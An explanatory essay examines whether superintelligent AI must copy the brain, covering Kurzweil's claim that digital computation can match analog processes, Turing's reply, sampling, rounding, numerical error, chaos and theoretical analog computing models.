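# Whether superintelligent AI must resemble the brain, and whether digital computation covers all that analog computation can do

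## The claim, its two steps and the terms it uses

For most of the history of computing, the human brain was the only example of general intelligence that anyone could study. Unlike a digital computer, it has slow cells that act in parallel, and much of their activity varies smoothly instead of switching between on and off. Since the 1940s, mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have argued over how closely a thinking machine would have to resemble the brain. One common view is that the resemblance can be slight, because digital computers can reproduce the behavior of any smoothly varying system as accurately as anyone wants, but smoothly varying systems can't do the same for every digital computer.

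The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) stated the premise of this argument compactly in *The Singularity Is Near*. He was answering critics who held that digital bits are too rigid for the gradations of biological intelligence because they are either on or off. He replied that digital computation can reproduce analog processes "to any desired level of accuracy", but "the converse statement is not true". He makes the point three times in the book, with varying confidence. In the chapter on the brain he writes flatly that an analog computer cannot simulate all the functions of a digital one, but in his detailed reply to the critics he says more cautiously that the reverse is "not necessarily the case". He gives no argument for this limit on analog computers in any of the three passages. To support the claim that digital computation can reproduce analog processes, he points to floating-point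 numbers, which computers store as a fixed number of digits and a marker for where the point goes.

### What the words mean

An analog computer represents quantities by physical magnitudes, such as voltages or lengths, and computes by letting those magnitudes interact. A digital computer represents everything by a finite set of distinct symbols, usually 0 and 1, and changes them step by step. In *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020), the philosopher Corey Maley traces the whole difference to how the two kinds of machine represent numbers. Elsewhere, Maley illustrates this with two thermometers that both show 29 degrees. In the mercury thermometer, the height of the column represents the temperature, so a higher temperature means a taller column. The electronic one displays a 2 and a 9, and the reader knows by convention that the 2 counts tens. Similarly, an analog computer can represent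 29 as 29 volts in a single circuit element, while a digital computer holds it in binary as 11101, which takes five separate voltages (5, 5, 5, 0 and 5 volts).

Many writers equate "analog" with "continuous"; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, for instance, describes analog computers as machines that manipulate continuous variables. Maley objects that historical analog computers also had parts whose values changed in steps. One component used rotating hands, like a clock's, to open and close circuits and so produce a step function, and in that machine six volts still stood for the number six. He is right about the history, but the continuous case is the one that matters for Kurzweil's claim. A digital machine can list every level of a magnitude that takes only a limited number of them, but finite strings of digits cannot exactly represent every value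 in a continuous range. Digital machines also record a changing signal only at separate moments, and the sampling theorem states when such measurements are enough to recover the whole signal.

Precision is the number of levels of a quantity that can be reliably told apart. Engineers measure it in bits, where b bits correspond to 2^b levels. With a 30-centimetre ruler marked in millimetres, a person can tell about 300 lengths apart, which is slightly more than 8 bits. Finer marks would not help a person whose hand shakes by a millimetre. The shaking is noise, a random disturbance that limits precision.

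A simulation is a program that reproduces a system's behaviour to a stated accuracy, however the program works internally. A flight simulator, for example, responds to the controls much as an aeroplane would, although it has no wings. A brain emulation is a much more detailed simulation that reproduces what a particular brain does, neuron by neuron.

An artificial neural network is much looser. It is a program made of layers of simple units joined by numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. The software that recognises a phone owner's face is one example. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. In the early model Kurzweil describes, a unit barely responds until the total reaches a threshold, then fires, roughly as a nerve cell does.

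Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at practically all intellectual work. A chess program on a phone already beats the world champion, but only at chess. A superintelligent system would have that kind of lead in contract law and particle physics as well.

The word "analog" is easily confused with "analogue" in the older sense of a likeness, for which Merriam-Webster gives the example of tofu as a meat analogue. According to Grammarist's *Analog vs. analogue*, American writers tend to use the short spelling for electronics and the long one for likenesses, while writers elsewhere use the long spelling for both. The two senses share a root, and a 1967 textbook that Maley quotes describes analog computing as "computation by analogy", since a voltage in the machine behaves like, say, the position of a weight on a spring. But a machine can be an analogue of something without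 being an analog computer. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described parts of digital machines as "analogs of nerve cells", meaning likenesses. A digital program can be a close analogue of a brain, while an analog circuit that solves the equation of a spring is not one. "The brain is analog" therefore does not imply "AI needs an analogue of the brain", because the two statements use different senses of the word.

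The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, on The Brains Blog, describes a March 1950 conference at which neurophysiologists and mathematicians debated whether the brain is more analog or more digital. Even these specialists used the words in at least three senses: for the kind of variable (continuous or discrete), for the kind of machine, and for the way a signal encodes information. A nerve impulse either happens or does not, so as a variable it is digital. But nerve cells often encode information in the rate of their impulses, with a louder sound producing a faster rate, which makes the code analog. The logician Walter Pitts remarked at the meeting that the two kinds of device "are not logical opposites". Piccinini concludes that the nervous system computes in a way of its own, neither analog nor digital, while Maley thinks neural computation is probably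 analog computation. The premise that the brain is analog is therefore less settled than either side of the popular debate tends to assume.

### Turing's reply to the argument from continuity

Turing addressed the objection that the brain is analog 55 years before Kurzweil did. His paper replaces the question of whether machines can think with a game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The only machines he allowed in the game were digital computers, which belong to a class he called discrete-state machines. These jump suddenly from one definite state to another. He conceded that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, because everything moves continuously. A light switch, for example, passes through positions between off and on, but one can ignore them for most purposes. Discrete-state machines are special because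 small errors do not grow, so someone who knows the present state reasonably well can predict the state many steps later.

The objection starts from the fact that the nervous system lacks that property. A small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the size of the outgoing impulse. According to the objection, we therefore cannot expect a machine with only discrete states to mimic a nervous system.

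Turing agreed that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine" and that a discrete machine must differ from a continuous one. But he denied that the questioner could take any advantage of the difference. To make this clearer, he replaced the brain with a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, a mechanical analog computer of the 1930s. Maley explains that in its central part, a small upright wheel rests on a turntable that revolves at a steady speed, and the wheel spins faster the farther it sits from the centre. If the wheel slides in and out to follow the value of a function, its total number of turns gives the area under the function's curve, so the machine integrates the function without using digits.

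Now suppose that the questioner asks for the value of pi, which is about 3.1416. A digital computer could not predict exactly which answer a given analyser would type. It could, however, give the right sort of answer. Turing suggested that it choose at random among five values with these probabilities:

| Answer typed | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

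A questioner who saw only the typed answers would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. The digital machine could calculate pi far more accurately than this, but to pass for an analyser it has to give less accurate answers.

Turing's standard of success differs from Kurzweil's. The digital computer has to reproduce the pattern of the analyser's answers, including its errors, but does not have to match what a particular analyser does on a particular occasion. This standard seems sensible for a system as sensitive as a nervous system, because the slightest disturbance would also change what the original does.

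The example has a gap, because a differential analyser is simple enough for someone to write down its probabilities, and nobody could do that for a brain. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* that the reply "simply asserts" that a program can approximate the brain as closely as desired. Turing seems to have noticed the difficulty. In a 1951 radio talk he added the condition that the machine to be imitated must be "of the sort whose behaviour is in principle predictable by calculation", and he mentioned the physicist Arthur Eddington's view that quantum indeterminacy makes such prediction impossible even in theory.

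Graham Oppy and David Dowe raise a different objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. If a digital machine wins the game, someone who believes that only continuous machines can really think will conclude that the game is a poor test. Oppy and Dowe would rather ask why anyone should be so confident of that belief, and they cite the philosopher Ned Block's point that nothing in the concept of intelligence rules out beings with digital working parts. Their criticism of Turing is fair if the topic is what counts as thought, but it is weaker for superintelligence, which is defined only by performance.

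Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 284 people and had questioners chat for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time. When OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, questioners took it for the human in 73% of its games. With only minimal instructions the figure was 36%, and for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, it was 23%. Turing had predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly. Against GPT-4.5 in its persona, questioners were right 27% of the time. Most of them made small talk and few probed reasoning, so the experiment hardly tested whether people can detect that a machine is discrete. Still, the result fit Turing's prediction, and GPT-4.5 is not a simulation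 of a nervous system.

### Two steps

The popular argument has two steps. The first is Kurzweil's premise that digital computation can do whatever analog computation can, to any desired accuracy. The second is the conclusion that advanced AI need not copy the brain. The problem is in the inference from the first step to the second.

If step one is true without qualification, it follows only that the brain's analog character is no reason to build AI out of analog parts, because a digital machine with enough speed and memory could do the same job. Turing showed that one digital computer can mimic any discrete-state machine, but he added that someone must program it afresh for each machine. A result of this kind guarantees, at best, that some program would behave as a brain does. It doesn't show what that program looks like, and the only one that works might be a neuron-by-neuron copy. Turing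 described the remaining problem as "mainly one of programming" and proposed to write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it.

Kurzweil's own book is the clearest evidence that step one does not lead to step two, because he uses step one to support something close to the opposite of step two. His "game plan" for human-level AI is to reverse engineer the brain, extract its methods and run them on modern computers. Step one makes that plan feasible, because if digital machines can simulate analog processes, engineers can copy the brain in software. Kurzweil does not insist on copying every detail, but the brain supplies the design at whichever level of detail engineers choose. He estimates that reproducing what the brain's regions do would take 10^16 calculations per second, and that simulating the processes inside each cell would take 10^19.

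Getting from step one to step two requires a further premise, that more than one kind of program can produce intelligence and that people can find one without copying it from the brain. This premise is about programs and engineering, so the record of working AI systems might establish it, but theorems about signals cannot. Someone could also reject step one and still accept step two, if they believed that brains have some analog ability no digital machine can match but that intelligence does not depend on it.

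The argument does not depend on the second half of Kurzweil's statement, that analog machines cannot do the same for digital ones. Mathematicians have explored whether an ideal analog computer could match a digital one in everything, in theorems on the equivalence of the two. Even if it could, AI would not need analog hardware any more than before.

"To any desired accuracy" also leaves out efficiency. Turing set speed aside when he argued that one machine can do every computing job. Kurzweil concedes that analog computing is potentially thousands of times more efficient, because a few transistors can perform an analog operation that would take thousands or tens of thousands digitally. Even if digital hardware could replace analog hardware in principle, analog hardware could still be useful in practice, or even necessary when power is limited.

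### Four levels of likeness and three questions

"Copying the brain" is ambiguous because a system can be brain-like at four levels. In hardware, engineers can build circuits that work physically as nerve tissue does; Kurzweil cites the engineer Carver Mead, who modeled silicon circuits on mammalian neural circuits. In the cell model, a program can treat a neuron as a weighted sum with a threshold, or it can reproduce the sudden shifts in output that arise in a real cell's branches and synapses. Wiring is the pattern of connections, which designers can copy from a brain or choose themselves. The learning rule determines how connections change with experience. According to Kurzweil, a newborn's connections are mostly random, and those that help it make sense of the world survive.

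A system can resemble the brain at one of these levels and differ at the others. The auditory researcher Lloyd Watts built a model of a large part of human hearing from studies of particular types of neuron and their connections, then ran it as software on a computer. The model resembles the brain in its cells and wiring but not in its hardware. Turing thought hardware was the least interesting level at which to look for a resemblance. He called the fact that brains and modern computers both use electricity "only a very superficial similarity", because Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, designed in the nineteenth century, was to be a digital computer made entirely of mechanical parts. He advised looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead.

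The dispute over whether AI must resemble the brain therefore contains three questions, which call for different evidence. The first is whether AI needs analog hardware. Step one bears directly on this, as do measurements of how precise nerve cells are and how much energy different chips use. The second is whether AI needs a close copy of the brain, with realistic cells, measured wiring and biological learning. Step one leaves this open, and the evidence has to come from brain simulations and from AI systems that don't copy the brain closely. The third is whether AI needs something loosely like a neural network, with many simple units, adjustable connections, and learning in place of hand-written rules. A person can consistently answer no to the first two questions and yes to the third. Kurzweil comes close to this position when he writes that the purpose of reverse engineering the brain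 is to understand its "key information-processing methods", and that nobody needs to reproduce a neuron's digestion.

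## How digital numbers stand in for continuous signals

A digital machine makes up to three approximations when it reproduces an analog process. It samples, measuring a changing quantity only at separate moments. It rounds each measurement to a limited number of digits. If it has to calculate what the process will do next, rather than just record it, it also advances in small time steps. Each approximation introduces an error, which engineers can usually shrink by using more memory or computing time.

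### Sampling

A digital sound recording is a list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at one moment. Claude Shannon's *Communication in the Presence of Noise* (1949) proved that if a signal contains no frequencies above W cycles per second, its values at moments 1/(2W) seconds apart determine it completely, including between those moments. An hour of a television signal with frequencies up to 5 million hertz (cycles per second) can therefore be represented by 36 billion numbers.

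Any signal is a sum of waves, and intuitively, a signal without fast waves can't change much in less than half a cycle of its fastest one. Shannon's proof makes this exact using the signal's spectrum, which is how much of each frequency the signal contains. If the spectrum covers only a limited band, one can write it as a Fourier series, a sum of simple waves with one coefficient each. Those coefficients are the samples, apart from a constant factor, so the samples determine the spectrum, which determines the signal. To rebuild the signal, one places a pulse of the shape sin(x)/x at each sample, scales it to that sample's height and adds up all the pulses. Each pulse is zero at all the other sample points, so the sum passes through every sample.

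Several engineers found the principle independently, as Ferreira and Higgins (2011) recount in *The Establishment of Sampling as a Scientific Principle*. One of them, Herbert Raabe, was building a system in 1930s Germany that sent several telephone calls over one line. He found that sampling a wave creates spurious waves at other frequencies, the lowest of which equals the sampling rate minus the wave's own frequency. If the original wave lies below half the sampling rate, the spurious ones all lie above half, and a filter can remove them. Otherwise they land among the true frequencies. At 20,000 samples per second, for example, a steady tone of 12,000 hertz can produce the same numbers as one of 8,000 hertz, and nobody can tell from the samples which it was. A tone at exactly half the rate is also unsafe, because every sample might fall where the wave crosses zero. Sampling is therefore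 safe when the signal has no frequencies at or above half the sampling rate.

No real signal meets this condition perfectly. Slepian (1976), in *On Bandwidth*, points out that a signal with strictly limited frequencies would have to go on forever. But it also makes little physical sense to say that a pair of copper wires carries energy at 10^20 hertz. He therefore calls a signal band-limited "at level ε" if its energy outside the band is too small for instruments to detect. Every signal with finite energy meets this looser condition for some band. In practice, engineers filter out most of the high frequencies before sampling, and whatever gets through shows up as a small error at lower frequencies. Sampling a real signal is therefore never perfect, but a good filter and a high enough sampling rate can make the error too small to measure.

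### Rounding

Each sample could still have infinitely many digits, so a digital machine has to round it to one of the 2^N levels that N bits can distinguish. If neighbouring levels are q apart, rounding to the nearest one causes an error of at most q/2.

Ching Man, in *Quantization Noise*, a tutorial from the chip maker Analog Devices, derives the typical size of this error. If every error between −q/2 and q/2 is equally likely, the average of the squared error is q²/12. The root-mean-square error, which is the square root of that average, is then q/√12, or about 0.29 of a step. Man compares this with the largest sine wave that fits into the range and gets a simple rule:

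signal-to-noise ratio = 6.02N + 1.76 decibels

Each extra bit halves the step between adjacent digital levels, which improves the ratio of signal to rounding error by about 6 decibels. Decibels are a logarithmic scale on which doubling the size of a signal adds about 6. The rule assumes that the rounding error is unrelated to the signal, which is usually true with more than 6 bits unless the sampling rate is an exact multiple of the signal's frequency. Real converters also have electrical flaws, which always leave them with fewer effective bits than their nominal number, according to the engineering site Test & Measurement Tips.

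For example, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane is about −70 millivolts (mV) at rest and may reach about +40 mV during an impulse, a range of 110 mV. Eight bits divide this range into 256 levels, which are 0.43 mV apart. The rounding error is at most about 0.21 mV, and its root-mean-square is 0.12 mV. At 20,000 samples per second, a one-millisecond impulse gets 20 samples, and the recording takes up 20 kilobytes per second. Sixteen bits would double the storage and make the steps 256 times finer.

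The value of finer steps depends on noise. Suppose the voltage also jitters at random by about 0.5 mV. The squares of unrelated errors add, so the total error with 8 bits is √(0.5² + 0.12²), or a little under 0.52 mV. With 16 bits it is 0.50 mV. The extra bits remove about 3% of the error, and more bits could not remove the rest. Shannon estimated that the number of levels one can reasonably tell apart is about √((P + N)/N), where P is the power of the signal and N here is the power of the noise. For a sine wave that fills the 110 mV range, this gives about 78 levels, or just over 6 bits.

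Shannon wrote that a difference smaller than the noise becomes detectable if it lasts long enough, because each sample adds a little evidence. Averaging the samples doesn't require finer digital levels. The noise moves the readings back and forth between neighbouring levels, and the share of readings at each level shows the value in between.

Slepian's discussion of models suggests that an analog brain is unlikely to use digits that no instrument can read. He observes that few people would board a plane if its designers' model predicted stable flight for an irrational value of some parameter and disaster for a nearby rational one. A brain whose thoughts depended on the hundredth digit of a voltage would be just as fragile, because noise constantly changes that digit. Finding out how many digits nerve tissue does use requires measurement, which researchers have attempted for synapses, the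 junctions between nerve cells.

### Stepping through time

Unlike a recording, which only has to store what a cell did, a simulation has to compute what the cell will do next. It usually does this with differential equations, which give a quantity's rate of change at each moment. A simple example is dx/dt = −x, in which x falls at a rate equal to its current value, much as charge leaks out of a capacitor. If x starts at 1, its exact value at time 1 is 1/e, or about 0.3679.

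Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, solve this equation in both ways. Their analog program is a single integrator, a circuit that adds up its input over time, with its output wired back to its input. The voltage then falls smoothly as the equation requires. Their digital program uses Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant for a short time, here 0.01. Since x starts at 1, its rate of change is −1, and after the first step x is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. After the second it is 0.99 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9801. It takes 100 such steps to reach time 1. Different step sizes give these results:

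| Size of step | Number of steps | Computed value at time 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3487 | 0.0192 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.3660 | 0.00185 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.3677 | 0.00018 |

The computed value is always too low because x falls more slowly towards the end of each step than at its start, but Euler's method uses the starting rate for the whole step. Making the steps ten times smaller makes the error about ten times smaller. With a more refined, second-order method, the same change makes the error about a hundred times smaller.

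In *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, the mathematician Robert Corless (2025) recommends another way to think about the error. A good numerical method gives the exact solution to a slightly different problem. In this example, with steps of 0.01, all the computed values lie on the exact solution of dx/dt = −kx, where k is about 1.005 instead of 1. An analog integrator whose components were off by half a percent would produce practically the same curve. From this point of view, the digital program is as good as an analog machine with slightly inaccurate parts, and the programmer controls the inaccuracy by choosing the step size.

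The step size must be chosen with some care. Corless simulated a simplified model of a star moving through a galaxy. The star's true motion was regular, and so was the computed motion with steps of 1.175, but with steps of about 1.234 it looked chaotic. He could tell this chaos was spurious because the star's energy, which should have stayed constant, sometimes varied by twice its starting value.

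Steps can also be too small for the number of digits. Suppose a simulated nerve cell's voltage should rise by 0.01 mV per step, but the program rounds it each time to levels 0.43 mV apart. The voltage will round back to the same level after every step and never move. *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision* (Ah-Weng and Coveney, 2026) mentions this kind of stagnation as a known danger of low-precision simulation. A program may therefore need more digits to compute a signal than to record it, even if the signal is noisy. Alternatively, it can round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result right on average.

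### Chaos

In the cases so far, finer approximations have made the final result proportionally more accurate. This is not true of a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially. Chaos is the most serious difficulty for the claim that digital machines can match analog ones to any desired accuracy.

One simple chaotic rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. Starting from 0.2, this gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and so on. Starting from 0.201, it gives 0.402, 0.804, 0.608 and 0.216. After eight steps the first sequence is at 0.2 and the second at 0.456, so an error of 0.001 has grown to 0.256. In binary, doubling shifts every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part removes the digit in front. Each step therefore removes one bit of the starting value, so each extra bit allows one more step of accurate prediction.

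A computer that stores a fixed number of bits eventually runs out of them, and the sequence reaches zero and stays there. Under the exact rule, the sequence from almost any starting point keeps moving over the whole range forever. *When Chaos Meets Computers*, a 2004 paper, concludes that digital computers can't reproduce the true long-run behaviour of this rule and some closely related ones, even at high precision. The result does not carry over directly to most other chaotic systems.

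The same growth of errors appears in more realistic equations. Corless solved the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system from atmospheric research, with two different error tolerances, one ten times stricter than the other. At time 50, the first run gave 2.04 for one of the three variables and the second gave −3.41. The two runs didn't agree on a single digit of the other two variables either. Errors in this system grow by a factor of e about every 1.1 units of time, so a tenfold improvement in accuracy extends the prediction by only about 2.5 units.

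The objection that Turing answered rested on this kind of sensitivity in nerve cells. If brains are chaotic even in part, no digital copy can follow a particular brain for long. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, discuss a version of this argument that some researchers have used to deny that computers could be conscious. They accept that a machine with finite precision can't reproduce the exact path of a continuous chaotic system. But they reply that such a system stays close to a set of states, called an attractor, and that a digital simulation can leave the original's path and still have the same long-run statistics. Climate models, for example, can't predict whether it will rain in Berlin on a given day in ten years, but they can reproduce how hurricanes form, how large they get and how fast they move.

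Corless's two runs illustrate the reply. They ended with completely different numbers, but their plots looked the same, and he reports that small disturbances hardly change the share of time the system spends in each region.

More fundamentally, an analog copy would not stay on the path either. Corless defines chaos through two copies of a system that start in the same state and undergo slightly different disturbances. The copies soon separate, however small the disturbances are. Two identical brains would drift apart in this way because the random motion of their molecules would differ, and so would two runs of the same brain. No physical copy could therefore meet a stricter standard than Turing's, which requires only the right pattern of answers. AI doesn't need an exact match anyway, since a machine can be as capable as a physicist without reproducing a particular physicist's thoughts.

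Noise even helps with the doubling rule. The digital version fails because it runs out of digits, but if the program adds a random bit at the right-hand end after each step, the sequence never gets stuck. It then has the same statistics as the true rule started from a random point, to as many digits as the program stores. After a few dozen steps, the state of a physical device that followed the rule would likewise depend mostly on noise that had entered along the way.

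The claim that the statistics survive has limits. Ah-Weng and Coveney tested it on four simple chaotic rules, including the doubling rule, at every precision from 1 to 24 bits. A computer has only finitely many states, and rounding can send two different states to the same successor, after which they never separate. For the logistic map, in which x becomes 4x(1 − x), they began with about a billion possible states at 24 bits. After 100 steps, fewer than a million remained reachable. At 11 bits, 125 were left, and at 4 bits, only 2. As states disappear, the averages drift from their true values, usually sooner at lower precision. When the simulation started with the correct statistics, its error reached 0.01 after 381 steps at 24 bits but after only 12 at 11 bits.

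Running the simulation for longer can therefore make the statistics worse. At 24 bits, starting from evenly spread values, the logistic map gave its most accurate averages after 95 steps, and the error eventually grew to about 200 times what it was at that point. Using more bits does not always help either, since the eventual error was larger at 24 bits than at 23. Ah-Weng and Coveney suggest averaging over many short runs instead of one long one.

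These results are a good reason to check a simulation, but they are weak evidence against digital brains. Each of the four rules has a single variable, so the computer has relatively few states available. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, which may be why, as Ah-Weng and Coveney acknowledge, weather and climate models have done well even at reduced precision. A simulated brain would have billions of variables. Still, the evidence from climate models rests more on experience than on proof. Corless writes that the statistics of long simulations are usually right, but that nobody can fully explain why. He advises repeating the calculation with different tolerances to see which results stay the same.

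### What "any desired accuracy" promises

For a well-behaved process with known equations, some combination of sampling rate, number of digits and time step will keep the digital result within a stated tolerance over a fixed length of time. The tolerance has to be set first, because no single combination meets every tolerance, and none can guarantee zero error. In a chaotic process, the tolerance can apply to the exact path only for a limited time. After that, it can apply only to statistics, such as how often a nerve cell fires, and the guarantee is weaker. The guarantee also excludes a few specially constructed equations whose solutions no computer can approximate.

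Extra digits take little memory, since doubling the storage for each number from 8 to 16 bits makes the rounding error 256 times smaller. Extra accuracy adds more to the computing time. With Euler's method, each further decimal digit of accuracy takes ten times as many steps. In the Lorenz system, a tenfold gain in accuracy extends the prediction by 2.5 units of time, so predicting 25 units further with this method would take about ten billion times as many steps per unit. Better methods greatly reduce the number of steps, but predicting further still requires more digits.

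Analog machines face a similar demand for precision. Ulmann and colleagues report a recent theorem that the memory a digital computer needs corresponds to the precision with which an analog machine must maintain its quantities. The analog machine's advantage is that all its parts work at once, so a larger problem takes more parts but not necessarily more time. A digital simulation has to update every variable at every step, and a brain has an enormous number of them. In the example above, recording one voltage from a single cell takes 20 kilobytes per second. Doing the same for all of the brain's roughly 86 billion nerve cells would take about 1.7 million gigabytes per second.

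## Whether an ideal analog machine can compute more

Kurzweil says that digital machines can reproduce what analog machines do, but not vice versa. Mathematicians have tested both claims on ideal machines, which are free of noise and have unlimited time and memory. The usual ideal digital computer is the Turing machine, which follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols one at a time on an endless tape. Given enough time, it can calculate anything an ordinary computer program can. The best-known ideal analog computer is a machine that Claude Shannon described in 1941.

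### Shannon's general purpose analog computer

According to Bournez and Pouly's *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), Shannon worked on the differential analyser at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He idealised the machine as a circuit with four kinds of unit. A constant unit outputs a fixed number, an adder outputs the sum of its two inputs, a multiplier outputs the product of its two inputs, and an integrator adds up its input over time. A circuit can have any finite number of these units, and its wires can form loops.

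Two integrators in a loop, for example, produce sine and cosine waves. If their outputs are y and z, one feeds z into the first integrator and −y into the second, so that the circuit obeys

dy/dt = z and dz/dt = −y

When y starts at 0 and z at 1, y follows a sine wave and z a cosine wave for as long as the machine runs.

The right-hand sides of such equations are always polynomials, because the circuit can combine its variables only by adding and multiplying. Mathematicians have proved that Shannon's machine can generate a function of time exactly when the function is part of the solution of a system of polynomial differential equations. Programming the machine therefore means choosing the polynomials and the starting values. Shannon had noticed the connection, but mathematicians took several decades to close the gaps in his argument, according to Ulmann and colleagues.

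Shannon's machine at first looked weaker than a digital computer. The standard example is the Gamma function, which extends factorials to the numbers between the whole numbers. Γ(5) is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and Γ(5.5) is about 52.3. Digital computers calculate it routinely, but Shannon's machine cannot produce it. Every function the machine produces satisfies a polynomial equation linking the function to its own rates of change, and Otto Hölder had already proved that the Gamma function satisfies no such equation.

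But this comparison is unfair to the analog machine, because Shannon required it to generate the function in real time, so that its output at time 5.5 must be Γ(5.5). A digital computer doesn't have to meet this requirement. It receives an input, works for a while and gives a more accurate answer the longer it runs. An analog machine can work the same way if the input is one of its starting values and the user reads the answer from a variable that converges to it.

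Square roots are a simple case. Suppose a circuit obeys dy/dt = x − y², where x is a fixed input. If y starts at 0, it rises toward √x, where dy/dt is zero. With x = 2, y reaches 1.256 at time 1, 1.404 at time 2 and 1.4136 at time 3, while the true root is about 1.4142.

Once the machine may compute by converging on the answer, the Gamma function is within its reach, and so is everything else that a digital computer can calculate. Olivier Bournez and three colleagues proved this in 2007 for functions of a number x in a fixed interval. A Turing machine can compute such a function f to any accuracy if and only if some system of polynomial differential equations has a variable y₁ that approaches f(x) and another, y₂, that limits the remaining error:

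|f(x) − y₁(t)| ≤ y₂(t), and y₂(t) shrinks to 0

Someone who wants accuracy to three decimal places waits until y₂ falls below 0.0005. The polynomials need only ordinary fractions as coefficients, so the machine contains no exotic constants.

### How a smooth machine runs a program

The surprising part of this theorem is that smoothly changing quantities can carry out the separate steps of a digital program. Bournez and Pouly explain that the main idea is to store a Turing machine's tape in the digits of a number. They write each 0 on the tape as the digit 0 and each 1 as the digit 2, then read the result as a fraction in base 4, so the tape 1011 becomes 0.2022.

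If the first symbol is 0, the number is at most 1/6. If it is 1, the number is at least 1/2. Because of this gap, a machine can read the symbol by checking whether the number is above or below 1/3, and an error of less than 1/6 does not change the result. To move on to the next symbol, it multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit it just read. To write a symbol in front, it divides by 4 and adds a new digit. An analog circuit can perform all of these operations.

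The machine also has to carry out its steps one after another, although its variables change continuously. In one construction, a sine wave makes two variables take turns changing. While the wave is positive, the first variable moves to the next state of the computation and the second stays still. While the wave is negative, the second copies the first. The states in this version are whole numbers, and the equations round each value before using it, which removes errors of up to 1/4. Later constructions do the same using only polynomials.

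Kurzweil's claim about analog machines is therefore false for ideal ones, which can do everything digital machines can and need few analog parts to do so. Šíma (2021), in *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages*, considers networks whose units are either on or off, apart from a few that can take any value between 0 and 1. A network with three of these analog units can simulate any Turing machine, but a network with only one cannot even check whether a row of zeros is followed by equally many ones.

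The same theorem supports the other half of the statement, since a digital computer can calculate whatever Shannon's machine computes. However, some other ideal analog machines seem able to compute things that a digital computer can't.

### Numbers with infinitely many useful digits

In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), Siegelmann and Sontag studied neural networks in which each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, with sums below 0 set to 0 and sums above 1 set to 1. If all the weights are fractions, these networks have the same power as Turing machines. If even one weight can be any real number, used with unlimited precision, the networks can answer questions that no Turing machine can.

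Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. But each program does one or the other, and a single number can hold all the answers. If all programs are numbered, the first binary digit after the point can be 1 if program 1 stops and 0 if it doesn't, the second digit can do the same for program 2, and so on. If the number began 0.1011, programs 1, 3 and 4 would stop and program 2 would run forever. A machine with this exact number inside it could settle any case by looking up a digit.

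Siegelmann and Sontag encode their table more efficiently. For each input length, they take a circuit of logic gates that gives the right answers for all inputs of that length. They describe each circuit with the digits 0, 2, 4 and 6, put an 8 before every description, and treat the endless sequence of digits as one number in base 9, which is the special weight. A network of roughly 1,000 units reads off digits until it reaches the circuit for the length of its input, then computes that circuit's output. With enough time, such a network can answer any yes-or-no question about strings of symbols, though for almost all such questions the time grows exponentially with the length of the string.

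The extra power comes from the stored table, not from analog processing. A digital computer that received the same digits from outside could give the same answers. Theorists call such digits "advice", and within a reasonable time limit Siegelmann and Sontag's networks can do exactly what a Turing machine with advice can. Siegelmann (1996) describes machines with advice as "stronger, though non-realizable". *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) reviews later work that also ties a network's power to the amount of information in its weights.

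Siegelmann and Sontag defended real-number weights on the ground that nature may contain them. The stiffness of a spring or the resistance of a wire might be a number that no program can calculate, and a system's long-term behaviour depends on its exact value. But they conceded that fractions would produce the same qualitative behaviour over any finite time, and brains only run for a finite time. The digits of a wire's resistance might also follow no rule and still not encode the answers to any useful problem. To build a number that did encode them into a machine, an engineer would need to know all the answers beforehand.

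*Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) makes the more basic objection that describing physical quantities with real numbers, which have infinitely many digits, doesn't show that the quantities themselves have infinitely many digits. The extra power comes from this infinite precision, which the physical system may lack.

The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a different example in the wave equation, which describes how sound and other waves spread. They constructed a starting state that a computer can calculate to any accuracy, but that the equation turns into a state no computer can calculate. The construction relies on the fact that waves in three dimensions can converge on a point. The wave's height at that point depends on both the height and the steepness of the starting shape. Ever finer ripples in the starting shape can make its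 steepness incalculable while hardly affecting its height.

This result still appears in debates about AI. Campero, Shiller and colleagues cite it twice in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (November 2025), a survey of 14 objections to the idea that digital systems could be conscious. They cite it first in support of an objection based on chaos, and again under the objection that consciousness requires analog processing, where they write that analog computers can compute the solutions of some differential equations that digital systems cannot. They don't endorse either objection, and they add that nobody knows whether brains compute anything of this kind.

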